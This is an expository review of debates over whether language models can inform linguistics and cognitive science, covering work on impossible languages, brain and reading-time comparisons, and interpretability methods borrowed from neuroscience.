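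Futrell and Mahowald draw an analogy with the study of heredity. Gregor Mendel worked out the ratios in which traits pass from parents to offspring long before anyone understood DNA, and later discoveries explained his ratios without replacing them. They hope that language models will similarly let linguists extend formal theories of meaning to ordinary words and their contexts. They propose this as a research programme and don't claim that anyone has done it yet. For now, their best evidence that people can understand a model's language comes from grammar, where linguists had a good theory before the models existed.

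## The objection that language models are not models of human language

Linguists who follow Chomsky study a capacity of the human mind, and they use sentences as evidence about it. They may learn nothing about that capacity from a machine that produces good sentences in some other way. If so, even a perfect explanation of how GPT-2 makes verbs agree with their subjects would not advance linguistics.

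Several commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald make this objection, but for different reasons. Some say that a language model is the wrong kind of system to represent grammar. Others accept that it might represent grammar but deny that this would show how people represent it.

### Probabilities over strings

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping version of this objection in *Large language models are not about natural language*, where they call the models useless for linguistics. They argue that a language model analyses "flattened" strings of words by their probabilities, much as Markov did in 1913 with the vowels and consonants of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, whereas the human mind recursively builds phrases out of smaller phrases. In their view, the structure of the phrases determines what a sentence means, and the string is only the outward form of that structure.

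Futrell and Mahowald think this argument relies on an old result that no longer applies. In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Only the first is grammatical, but probably neither had occurred before, so he expected every statistical model to treat them as equally remote from English. That is true of a model that only counts the word sequences it has seen. But a system trained on strings may be able to represent more than strings, just as people who learn language from sound can represent more than sound.

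A probabilistic system can also be hierarchical. Here is a tiny grammar with invented probabilities:

| To build | Use | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | plural phrase + "are here" | 0.5 |
| Sentence | singular phrase + "is here" | 0.5 |
| Plural phrase | "the keys" | 0.8 |
| Plural phrase | "the keys to" + singular phrase | 0.2 |
| Singular phrase | "the cabinet" | 0.8 |
| Singular phrase | "the cabinet with" + plural phrase | 0.2 |

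This grammar produces "The keys to the cabinet are here" with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and it never produces the same sentence with "is". It assigns probabilities to strings, and it is also recursive, because its phrases can nest without limit.

The example shows only what is possible. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular network has learned hierarchical rules, and their results have varied. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, English speakers move "will", which belongs to the main clause, although "can" comes first. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks trained to form such questions relied on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later trained models on the same data with a different objective, and those models learned the hierarchical rule.

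Probability is still a poor measure of grammaticality. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, but it gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability 64 times lower, about 2⁻⁵⁵, because the words are rarer. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people's judgements of sentences also depend on word frequency, memory and plausibility. For both models and people, researchers have to design comparisons that isolate the grammar.

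Bolhuis and colleagues have a better argument, which is that children learn from far less input than large models do. Children also go through stages in which they use structures that don't occur in adult speech, and models show nothing similar. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the learning trajectories differ and hope that smaller models with more childlike training data will narrow the gap. For now, these differences count against using language models as models of how children learn, but they are little help in deciding whether a trained model represents grammar.

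The argument from energy use is weaker. Bolhuis and colleagues contrast the brain's 20 watts with a data centre in Memphis that needs 70 megawatts, but linguists mostly don't work with models that need that much power. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training one of the small models linguists use costs about 36 cents in electricity.

### Sharks, dolphins and aliens

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) says language models are good tools but objects to calling them model systems. A model in his sense must have parts and relationships that correspond to those of the thing it models. He looks for such correspondences at each of Marr's levels of analysis.

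He finds the claim plainly false at the implementation level, since the research behind today's models succeeded by giving up on copying biology. At the computational level, he suspects enthusiasts for language models of the same fault he sees in Chomsky's followers, which is wanting one elegant theory of something that evolved piecemeal. Even if such a theory succeeded, researchers would still have to connect it to what many specialised parts of the brain do in real time.

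The algorithmic level matters most here because Futrell and Mahowald expect systems that solve the same hard problem to tend towards similar mechanisms. Resnik answers that sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, yet sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echoes.

His other counterexample is a pair of programs that compute Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Both programs return 55 for the tenth number. An iterative program works up from the start, keeps the last two numbers in memory, and needs 8 additions. A simple recursive program computes the ninth and eighth numbers separately, each by the same method, and adds them. It needs 54 additions in total because it repeats so much work.

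Resnik also imagines two aliens who come to Earth, read nearly everything ever written within a year and become brilliant conversationalists. They let scientists examine their brains freely. He asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in those brains to correspond to ours. He says people expect this of language models because they assume that anything so good at something so human must work in a human way, which he calls an "argument from amazingness". Medical researchers have better reasons for choosing the animals they study. They use ferrets for influenza because ferrets' lungs are physiologically similar to ours, and mice for tumours because mice share the relevant genetic pathways.

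Futrell and Mahowald would be happy to study the aliens. They imagine dolphin scientists who study prey capture and come across some sharks that are easy to examine. The dolphins would have to question their assumptions about what catching prey requires. They could look for a more abstract description that fits both species' mechanisms, and check whether the different mechanisms lead to different behaviour.

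This is a good reason to study language models, but it concedes much of Resnik's point. A dolphin who discovered how sharks sense electric fields couldn't infer that dolphins do so too. She would need separate evidence about dolphins to learn anything about herself from the comparison. The disagreement is also partly about words, since many scientists call something a model system simply because it is easier to examine than what they want to understand.

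The remaining disagreement is about how likely convergence is. Resnik thinks it is less likely for language than for vision, because language breaks down into very different subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald cite psycholinguistic studies from the 1990s as evidence that people process sound, syntax and meaning in a much more unified way than that.

### Why a reader slows down

Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, make a narrower objection, which concerns how researchers use models to explain reading. They usually do it through surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

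surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

In the activation patching example, the invented probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet" were 0.40 for "are" and 0.05 for "is". The surprisal is therefore 1.3 bits for "are" and 4.3 bits for "is". According to surprisal theory, processing difficulty grows in proportion to surprisal. If each bit added 4 milliseconds to reading time, a reader would take 12 milliseconds longer to read "is" than "are".

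Nair and Phillips accept that surprisal generally predicts reading times well across many languages. But this approach reminds them of the 1960s, when psycholinguists tried to predict a sentence's difficulty from the number of grammatical transformations in its derivation. That theory is now a standard cautionary tale. We can't tell what a reader did from the total difficulty of a sentence or word. Someone might slow down at "is" because they expected "are", or because they searched their memory for a singular subject and failed to find one.

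They also list cases that surprisal handles badly. Waitresses serve customers more often than customers serve waitresses, so who does what to whom should affect how strongly a reader expects the verb "serve". A 2018 study by Chow and colleagues found that this effect is delayed in people. A language model's single probability for the verb can't represent an expectation that changes while the reader waits. They also cite a large benchmark study by Huang and colleagues, which found no evidence that surprisal explains readers' difficulty when a sentence's structure turns out to differ from the one they assumed.

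Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers must say which level they are explaining, and otherwise mainly take a more hopeful view of recent research. This does not answer the objection, which is mild because Nair and Phillips still want to use language models as components of more detailed accounts. Nair and Phillips are more enthusiastic about predictive coding models, in which each level of a network predicts the activity of the level below it. One of these models, whose authors include Nair and Resnik, predicts reading times about as well as language models of similar size.

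### Soft biases and hard limits

In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Rawski and Heinz argue against the idea that models learn language through soft, general-purpose biases. They say that every learner also has hard limits, because its design fixes which hypotheses it can consider. A preference for simple solutions helps only if it suits the problems the learner meets, so a supposedly general bias is specific to some set of problems.

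Futrell and Mahowald answer that hard limits in this sense are trivial, since nothing can learn an uncomputable rule, and that soft preferences matter much more in a large network. They call a bias domain-general if it doesn't restrict the learner to language, which is the usual meaning in cognitive science.

Futrell and Mahowald have the stronger argument about definitions. But Rawski and Heinz are right that "biases that suit language" is not an explanation until someone says which biases and why they suit it. Futrell and Mahowald's best candidate is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Rawski and Heinz say that whether a network has this bias depends on the network and the task.

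They also complain that language models have revealed almost no new phenomena and explained nothing of theoretical importance, while the tests for models depend on phenomena linguists discovered. Futrell and Mahowald point to steady progress since 2018 on filler–gap dependencies like the one in "What did Anna buy?". But most of that work tests what models have learned about a phenomenon linguists had already described, so it doesn't really answer the complaint. Information locality would be a better answer if it turned out to explain why languages have the word orders they do.

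### Output, representation and algorithm

Researchers who say that models and people are alike can mean different things. They may mean similar output, such as producing the same verbs, making the same mistakes or having trouble with the same words. They may mean similar representations, so that a model's activations can predict brain activity. Or they may mean a shared algorithm, which would require models and people to follow the same steps.

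Resnik's two Fibonacci programs show why this matters. They produce identical outputs and compute the same intermediate numbers, so probing for 5 or 8 would find both numbers in both programs. The programs differ only in their steps, a difference someone could detect from how much longer the recursive one takes.

How closely a model's output resembles people's also depends on which output researchers compare. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), another of the commentaries, notes that researchers can detect grammaticality in the surprisals of models trained only to predict text, but that the same models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. People can make these judgments, and much research in syntax relies on them.

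### Impossible languages

Some critics think we can learn nothing about English from neural networks' success with it, because the networks, like Ptolemy's model of the planets, are flexible enough to fit anything. Ptolemy used epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles. With enough of them he could have fitted any path, so the fit did not explain why planets move as they do. Chomsky and others have made this criticism testable by claiming that language models learn impossible languages, which no human community could have, as easily as real ones.

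Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald and Potts (2024) tested this on GPT-2 in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They created twelve impossible languages by applying rules to English text, along with three controls that stay close to English, and trained five models from scratch on each.

| Type of language | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Shuffle | Reorders the tokens of each sentence: at random, in a fixed order for each sentence length, within small windows, or with every second token first |
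| Reverse | Reverses the whole sentence or the part after a random point |
| Hop | Moves the verb's number marker four tokens or four words to the right, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks the singular |

They used perplexity to measure how well the models learned. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Every impossible language had a higher perplexity than its control. Random shuffling raised perplexity the most, reversal raised it much less, and the hop languages differed very little from their control.

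The hop languages matter most to linguists, because rules that count words are a standard example of what human grammars never contain. The models learned where the marker belonged in these languages, but they predicted it less well than in the control language, where it comes right after the verb.

Bolhuis and colleagues object that random shuffling leaves no structure, so the shuffled text is not a language of any kind. Bowers and Mitchell add, in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), that using a different word order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once, which would be harder to learn under any theory. Both points seem right, so the argument depends on the smaller differences.

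Tim Hunter also found a problem with the hop languages, discussed in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025). The control puts the marker straight after the verb, a position that a model could find by counting zero words instead of four, so it doesn't test a rule based on phrases. A fairer control would put the marker after the verb's object, however long it is. In "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", this rule and the four-word rule put the marker in the same place. With the object "his old and very messy bookshelf", the counting rule would put the marker after "very" and the phrase rule would put it at the end. If models learned the phrase rule more easily than the counting rule when the average distance between verb and marker was the same, that would be much better evidence of a human-like preference.

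Experiments with other languages have given less clear results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 tends to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but that perplexity doesn't separate the two groups completely. One impossible version of Italian had a slightly lower perplexity than Italian itself. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) argues that perplexity can't explain why some kinds of language don't exist if it differs much less between versions of one language than between real languages, and concludes that perplexity fails this test. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that language models perform equally well on scientific text written forwards and backwards.

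The strict test may be too demanding, though. In *Anything Goes?*, Arabic had the highest perplexity of the real languages and Chinese the lowest, and nobody thinks that Arabic is less possible than Chinese. Perplexity evidently also depends on other properties of a text, so it is fairer to compare each language with altered versions of itself. In those comparisons GPT-2 usually has lower perplexity on the real language, but the difference is often small and there are exceptions. These results refute the claim that models learn everything equally well, but they don't come close to showing that models have human biases.

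Futrell and Mahowald say that a model can be informative even if it can also learn impossible languages, and they doubt that people can learn only possible ones. They cite an experiment by Musso and colleagues (2003), in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment against this view, because a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Both can be right, since people performed similarly on the two kinds of rule even though their brain activity differed.

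Kallini and colleagues also applied activation patching to their hop models, using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. All three models learned the same solution, in which the subject's number stayed in the subject's column until about layer 3 and then moved to the column just before the marker. The control model reached nearly perfect results sooner, after about 1,500 training steps.

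So GPT-2 seems to process natural and counting rules in the same way, while the human brain apparently doesn't. If anything, this favours Bolhuis and colleagues. But the comparison is rough, because copying a whole column shows where the model stores the subject's number but not how it counts to four.

### Models and the brain's language network

The human language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, compared it with eight Pythia models, the largest almost 500 times the size of the smallest, at 34 points during training. For each comparison they followed these steps:

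1. They found the 128 units in the model that respond most selectively to sentences, just as neuroscientists locate the language network in a person.
2. They gave the model the same texts that volunteers had read or heard, and fitted a linear regression that predicts brain activity from those units.
3. They used the regression to predict brain activity for texts on new topics, and calculated the correlation with the actual recordings.
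4. They divided the correlation by an estimate of how well other people's brain activity predicts that person's. A correlation of 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.4 gives a score of 0.5.

The scores peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, less than 3% of the total, and then levelled off or fell. They followed the models' progress on tests of grammar more closely than their progress on world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving long afterwards. Early in training, models that were better at predicting the next word also resembled the brain more, but this relationship faded once the models became better than people at it.

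The pattern fits the view that the language network deals mainly with grammar and that other parts of the brain handle reasoning. But the scores are weak evidence about mechanism. Untrained models with random weights scored about half as well as trained ones, apparently because they still combine information from several words. Another common measure of similarity gave similar scores to models given the real texts and models given random tokens.

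*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) concludes that researchers still have no criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Murphy and colleagues cite Guido Meijer's paper on mouse neurons whose activity correlates with cryptocurrency prices.

Better evidence comes from experiments that use a model to control brain activity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes one in which researchers used a GPT-based model to find sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the language network. The sentences had the predicted effects in people who had not contributed data to the model. An accidental correlation would be unlikely to produce predictions that held in new people. However, the effects depended most on how surprising and well formed the sentences were, and systems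 with quite different algorithms could give similar estimates of both.

### Reading times

Models also become less like human readers as training continues. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured this by fitting two statistical models to reading times, one with basic properties of the words and one that also included surprisal. Their measure is the improvement in fit:

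ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it

Earlier research had found that a model's fit to human readers (ΔLL) rises until the model has been trained on about 2 billion tokens and then falls, although the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the number of tokens was a coincidence. Around the same point, models suddenly develop specialised attention heads, including the induction heads that continue repeated patterns. Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which made this transition happen at very different points. The peak in ΔLL moved with it in three of the four collections of reading data.

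They then switched off one head at a time. In Pythia-70m after 2 billion tokens, switching off the heads that behaved most like induction heads improved the fit most. In their small GPT-2 models the relationship was often reversed, so these heads can't be the whole explanation. When they changed the training to discourage specialised heads from forming, the later decline was smaller. They concluded that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards, and that this later learning makes it less human-like.

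Memory is probably part of the explanation. Induction heads can copy from anywhere in the text, while people soon forget exact wording. But according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), giving models a more human memory helped them learn language and made them worse at predicting reading times.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that language models predict reading times best when they work more like n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each word from only the last few, so it can't connect "keys" with a verb ten words later, as human readers do. If this is right, a good fit to reading times is poor evidence that a model reads the way people do. The fit may mostly reflect how much of ordinary reading depends on the last few words.

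### What would establish a shared algorithm

The parallel between attention and human working memory bears more directly on whether models and people process language in the same steps. Futrell and Mahowald cite Ryu and Lewis (2025) for the finding that details of the transformer architecture are more closely related than expected to models of working memory in sentence processing. In one common theory, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for a noun with the right properties, and similar nouns interfere with the search. An attention head also scores earlier words by how well they match the current word's query, and a wrong noun can get part of the weight. But a similar architecture doesn't show that a trained model and a person use it in the same way for the same task.

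Researchers could test this with two theories of why people make agreement errors after "The key to the cabinets". In one, the reader marks the whole phrase as singular or plural and carries that mark forward, but "cabinets" sometimes corrupts it. In the other, the reader searches memory for the subject on reaching the verb and sometimes finds "cabinets" instead.

| Test | Mark carried forward | Search back at the verb |
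|---|---|---|
| Stop the model's last column from attending to "key" | The model still predicts "is" | The model loses the subject's number |
| People read "The key to the cabinets is" | They sometimes slow down at "is" | They have little trouble, because "is" matches the subject |
| People read "The key to the cabinets are" | They sometimes miss the error | They sometimes miss the error |

Both theories predict the shared mistakes in the last row, so those mistakes are not enough to show that the model and the people work the same way. Evidence for a shared algorithm would require both to match the same column in the first two rows. The algorithm should then predict something new about both, such as which nouns will interfere most. Researchers would also need to show that an equally accurate model that works the other way predicts human reading less well. Otherwise, similar output could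 explain the whole result.

Aoyama and Wilcox come closest to this design because they changed a model's internals and measured the effect on its fit to human readers. But the heads they removed didn't correspond to a step in any theory of reading. If a model and people matched different columns, Futrell and Mahowald's dolphins would still have learned that there is more than one way to get the verb right.

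## Interpretability as cognitive science or neuroscience of artificial systems

Resnik's objections matter to someone who wants to use language models to learn about people, but much less to someone who wants to understand the models themselves. If his two aliens came to Earth, scientists would want to know how their brains worked even if the answer had nothing to do with human brains. On this view, a language model is a new kind of mind-like system, and cognitive science and neuroscience already have methods for studying it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as an opportunity for cognitive scientists, who have had relatively few kinds of mind to study in their field's roughly 70 years.

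Running a procedure from neuroscience on an artificial neural network is fairly easy, but it is harder to show that terms such as "belief" or "language network" still explain something when applied to a machine.

### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce or maintain some phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that mechanistic interpretability is mechanistic in this sense. Induction heads fit the definition well. The phenomenon is that a model that has seen "Naomi Saphra" earlier in a text continues the next "Naomi" with "Saphra". The parts are two attention heads, their activities are copying and searching, and the organisation is the order of their layers.

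A description of what a system does can be accurate without identifying the mechanism behind it. Millière and Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for attempts to settle what language models can do by pointing out that they predict the next token or multiply matrices. Both statements are true of every language model, so they can't explain why one model succeeds at a task and another fails.

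Millière and Buckner use interventionism to identify causes. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stayed the same. Biologists intervene when they remove a gene or use light to switch on particular neurons, and interpretability researchers do so when they patch activations. The causal relationship has a direction. If a researcher overwrites the mark for "plural" in the column of "keys", the model may switch from "are" to "is", but forcing the model to write "is" changes nothing in that column.

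Mechanisms also nest inside one another. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity within a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the channels that let ions through the neuron's membrane. Williams and colleagues conclude that no level is uniquely mechanistic. They therefore object to Sharkey and colleagues' phrase "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggests that each network has one correct set of parts. They would judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control, and the best division for detecting deception might differ from the best one for explaining generalisation.

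This seems right as long as it doesn't imply that any division is acceptable. Researchers with different purposes would all describe the multiplication network with its numbers arranged by exponent.

The philosophical definition specifies what kind of explanation to look for, but clocks also have mechanisms, and the study of clocks is not a cognitive science. Someone who regards interpretability as a science of minds therefore has to add something about strategy or subject matter.

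### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should investigate it as biologists investigate an organism. Components such as induction heads take on their roles during training, without anyone designing them.

They contrast this with most research on explainable AI, which offers different methods for different users and questions. An applicant might use one method to learn what to change in a form to get a different decision, but not to learn how the system works as a whole or what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this mistake, but researchers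 could explain it once they found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. An airport weapons scanner could have the same weakness.

Kästner and Crook borrow several strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition divides a behaviour into smaller functions, localisation assigns each function to some part of the system, and recomposition builds the system up again from what researchers think they have learned. Their case study is the work of Chris Olah's group on curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier:

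1. The group generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families, such as detectors of lines, curves or contrasts in colour.
2. They followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors to see what fed into them. Simple edge filters led to short lines, which led to longer lines and early curves, and these led to curves.
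3. They considered the rival hypothesis that the neurons recognised certain curved objects and not curves in general. To test it, they made artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons responded to all of them.
4. They set the connections of a new network by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and showed it the same images. It responded much as the original did.

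The last step, building the network by hand, is the most convincing, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably not have produced a network that behaved so similarly. But the whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3, which was already old when Kästner and Crook wrote, has 175 billion. They reply that researchers look for recurring patterns, not individual parameters. Many of the curve detectors, for instance, are rotated copies of one another. They say that how far a given network can be broken down into parts is an empirical question, and they accept that the work takes so many resources that it may only be worth doing where mistakes would be serious.

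Kästner and Crook compare the research strategies of interpretability and biology, but they say they don't mean that each computational method has a counterpart in a biology laboratory. Their argument is therefore compatible with the view that interpretability is an independent science that investigates its objects in the way that has worked for other complicated things nobody designed.

### From a location to an explanation

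Others borrow more specific ideas. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) sort the tools of neuroscience and interpretability by Marr's three levels, and argue that understanding biological or artificial networks takes tools from every level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* sorts tools from cognitive science by the same levels. One is rational analysis, in which researchers start from the problem a system faces and work out what a good solution would look like. Another is multidimensional scaling, which turns similarity judgements into a map where similar things are close together.

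*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) shows in more detail how the levels would work and adds a fourth to Marr's three. Its example is how a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

At the computational level, they define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The task is to take an incomplete fact, such as (France, capital, ?), and return the attribute that makes it true.

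At the algorithmic level, they describe a possible series of steps. The model raises the scores of words that go with the subject, of words that go with the relation, and of words that go with the two together. It then combines the scores and picks the highest. Here is how this might work if the model simply adds them, with invented numbers:

| Possible answer | From "France" | From "capital" | From both together | Total |
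|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| French | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Berlin | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

"France" alone would favour "French", and "capital" alone can't decide between Paris and Berlin.

The extra level covers primitives, the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. Vilas and colleagues propose a key-value memory as the primitive in this example. A key detects a pattern in the input, such as "France", and the matching value raises the scores of words associated with that pattern. At the implementation level, researchers look for parts of the network that could serve as this memory, and both multilayer perceptrons and attention layers can.

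This structure is needed because interpretability researchers often stop once they have found a component that matters. Vilas and colleagues cite work on editing facts in a GPT model. Earlier studies had located factual information in the perceptrons of the middle layers, but knowing the location did not guarantee a successful edit. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech depends on, but they understood much better what each part did after they had worked out which steps a listener's brain would need to carry out.

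Vilas and colleagues also warn against working only from the bottom up. Olah has described mechanistic interpretability as studying models "without a priori theories", and some neuroscientists had a similar hope when they set out to map every connection in the brain. Vilas and colleagues quote a critic who says such projects "overpromised and underdelivered". Researchers who claim to have no theory still have to decide which components to examine and which inputs to try. Cognitive scientists have made similar complaints since their field began. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), its founders thought neuroscience was premature while nobody knew which algorithms the neurons implemented.

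The framework is sensible, but there isn't much evidence yet that it leads to discoveries. Vilas and colleagues based their algorithm for recalling facts on an existing interpretability study, so in this case the levels only helped to organise a result that was already known. If researchers who started from a theory of the steps in recall could edit facts more reliably than those who started from a location in the model, that would be a good argument for the framework.

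### Finding a language network and switching it off

Neuroscientists find the language network in each person with a functional localiser, a short test that compares brain activity on the material of interest with activity on a closely matched control. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took the standard localiser for language and applied it to 18 language models:

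1. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded its activations in the last column after every layer.
2. For each unit, meaning one of the numbers in the column at one layer, they calculated how much more active it was for sentences than for non-words.
3. They took the units with the largest difference, usually the top 1%, to be the model's language network.
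4. In ten of the models, they switched these units off and compared the damage with what happened when they switched off the same number of random units.

To measure the difference in step 2, they used a t-value:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are both 240. If a unit averaged 1.2 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, and both standard deviations were 1, t would be 0.4/0.091, or 4.4. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per column, which makes 131,072 units and a language network of about 1,310 units.

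The intact models completed "The quick brown fox" in the usual way. With the top 1% of units switched off, Mistral-7B continued it with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it completed the sentence normally when random units were switched off instead. Switching off even the top 0.125% lowered scores on three collections of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.1 for random units. The selected units also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to arithmetic and computer code, as the brain's language network does.

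But there is an important difference from the brain. People with damage confined to the language network often have severe trouble with language but can still do arithmetic and reason about other people. When AlKhamissi and colleagues switched off a model's language units, it could no longer understand its input, so it couldn't do any task that came in words. They acknowledge this difference and attribute it to the model receiving only language. That may be true, but it leaves open whether they found a language network or just the units a model needs to process any normal text. The random units are a weak control here. A more informative control would be units that are just as active as the language units but respond equally to sentences and non-words.

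Localisers for other abilities gave mixed results. To find units specialised for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, they compared stories about someone with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. They found specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they tested each ability on only one benchmark.

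Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, got clearer results with bigger models and a different method. Their team is a sign that the fields are mixing, since it includes Jacob Andreas, who once joked about people reinventing probing, and the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, whose localiser AlKhamissi and colleagues used. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of minimal pairs, here pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

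For each task they looked for the neurons that mattered most, using attribution patching:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. A neuron with an activation of 1.5 on one problem and 0.5 on the other, and a gradient of 0.2, gets a score of (1.5 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.2. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the problems and the model's answer depends on that activation. The method is an approximation, so Han and colleagues also intervened directly. They replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with those from the alternative problem, and measured the loss of accuracy on every other task.

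| Neurons from a task in | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

After losing neurons important for language, the models made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason. Neuroscientists see this pattern in patients, but AlKhamissi and colleagues did not find it in their models. The most likely explanation is that the two teams selected different components. Comparing sentences with non-words selects whatever a model needs to handle normal text, while comparing "key" with "keys" selects what it needs to get the grammar right. The teams also examined different units and switched off different proportions of them. Whatever the reason, "language network" refers to two sets of components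 whose removal has very different effects.

The term "modular" could also mislead. On average, two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their most important neurons, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. The difference is large, but most of the important neurons for one task are still not among the most important for another task in the same domain.

The grouping might just reflect vocabulary, since problems about people contain words for feelings and problems about objects contain words for materials. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning weren't separate from each other. A direct check also found that similar wording didn't account for the whole result. Together these findings are good evidence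 against the simplest version of the vocabulary explanation. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways besides its ability to reason, so it would be better to compare weak and strong versions of the same model.

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general feature of intelligent systems, because brains and models both have it even though models are under no pressure to save energy. They think separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other. Brains and models aren't completely independent cases, though, since the models learned from text that people wrote.

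### Complete access and the microprocessor

Researchers can measure a model exactly and repeat an experiment on it perfectly. They can also try any intervention and undo it afterwards, whereas a patient's brain injury is permanent, and they can build networks that are easier to study. Kästner and Crook appeal to this kind of access when they answer the objection that biology is a poor example to follow because nobody understands the brain after decades of effort.

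Han and colleagues mention following information from language networks to reasoning networks as one experiment that models make possible. In the human brain, this would take recordings that are precise in both space and time, which are hard to get. In a model, researchers can record everything at once.

Only people who have a model's weights get these advantages. All six models that Han and colleagues studied are open. Outsiders can't study a company's best closed model this way, and they usually don't know what was in its training data.

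Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding. The standard cautionary example is Jonas and Kording's 2017 study, which applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Engineers understand the microprocessor completely, but the methods failed to explain how it works. Millière and Buckner cite the study on the difficulty of interpreting the effects of local damage.

A lesion experiment could mislead a researcher studying a calculator in which one part carries digits. The calculator doesn't need this part to add 12 and 34, because no column adds up to more than 9. It does need the part to multiply 17 by 5, because 7 times 5 is 35 and the 3 has to carry over. Without the part, it gives 55 instead of 85. If the researcher tested only additions like 12 + 34 and multiplications like 17 × 5, destroying the part would ruin multiplication and spare addition, and the researcher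 would wrongly report a multiplication module. The result would be repeatable, and more precision wouldn't correct the mistake. The researcher would need to test additions that require carrying, such as 17 + 25.

The same doubt applies to the results of Han and colleagues. Their lesions show that certain neurons matter for tasks they call physical reasoning, but not that these neurons perform physical reasoning. The tasks might all need some other operation that the remaining tasks rarely use. The wide range of tasks makes this less likely, but the analysis can't reveal a category that cuts across the four domains if few of the tasks depend on it.

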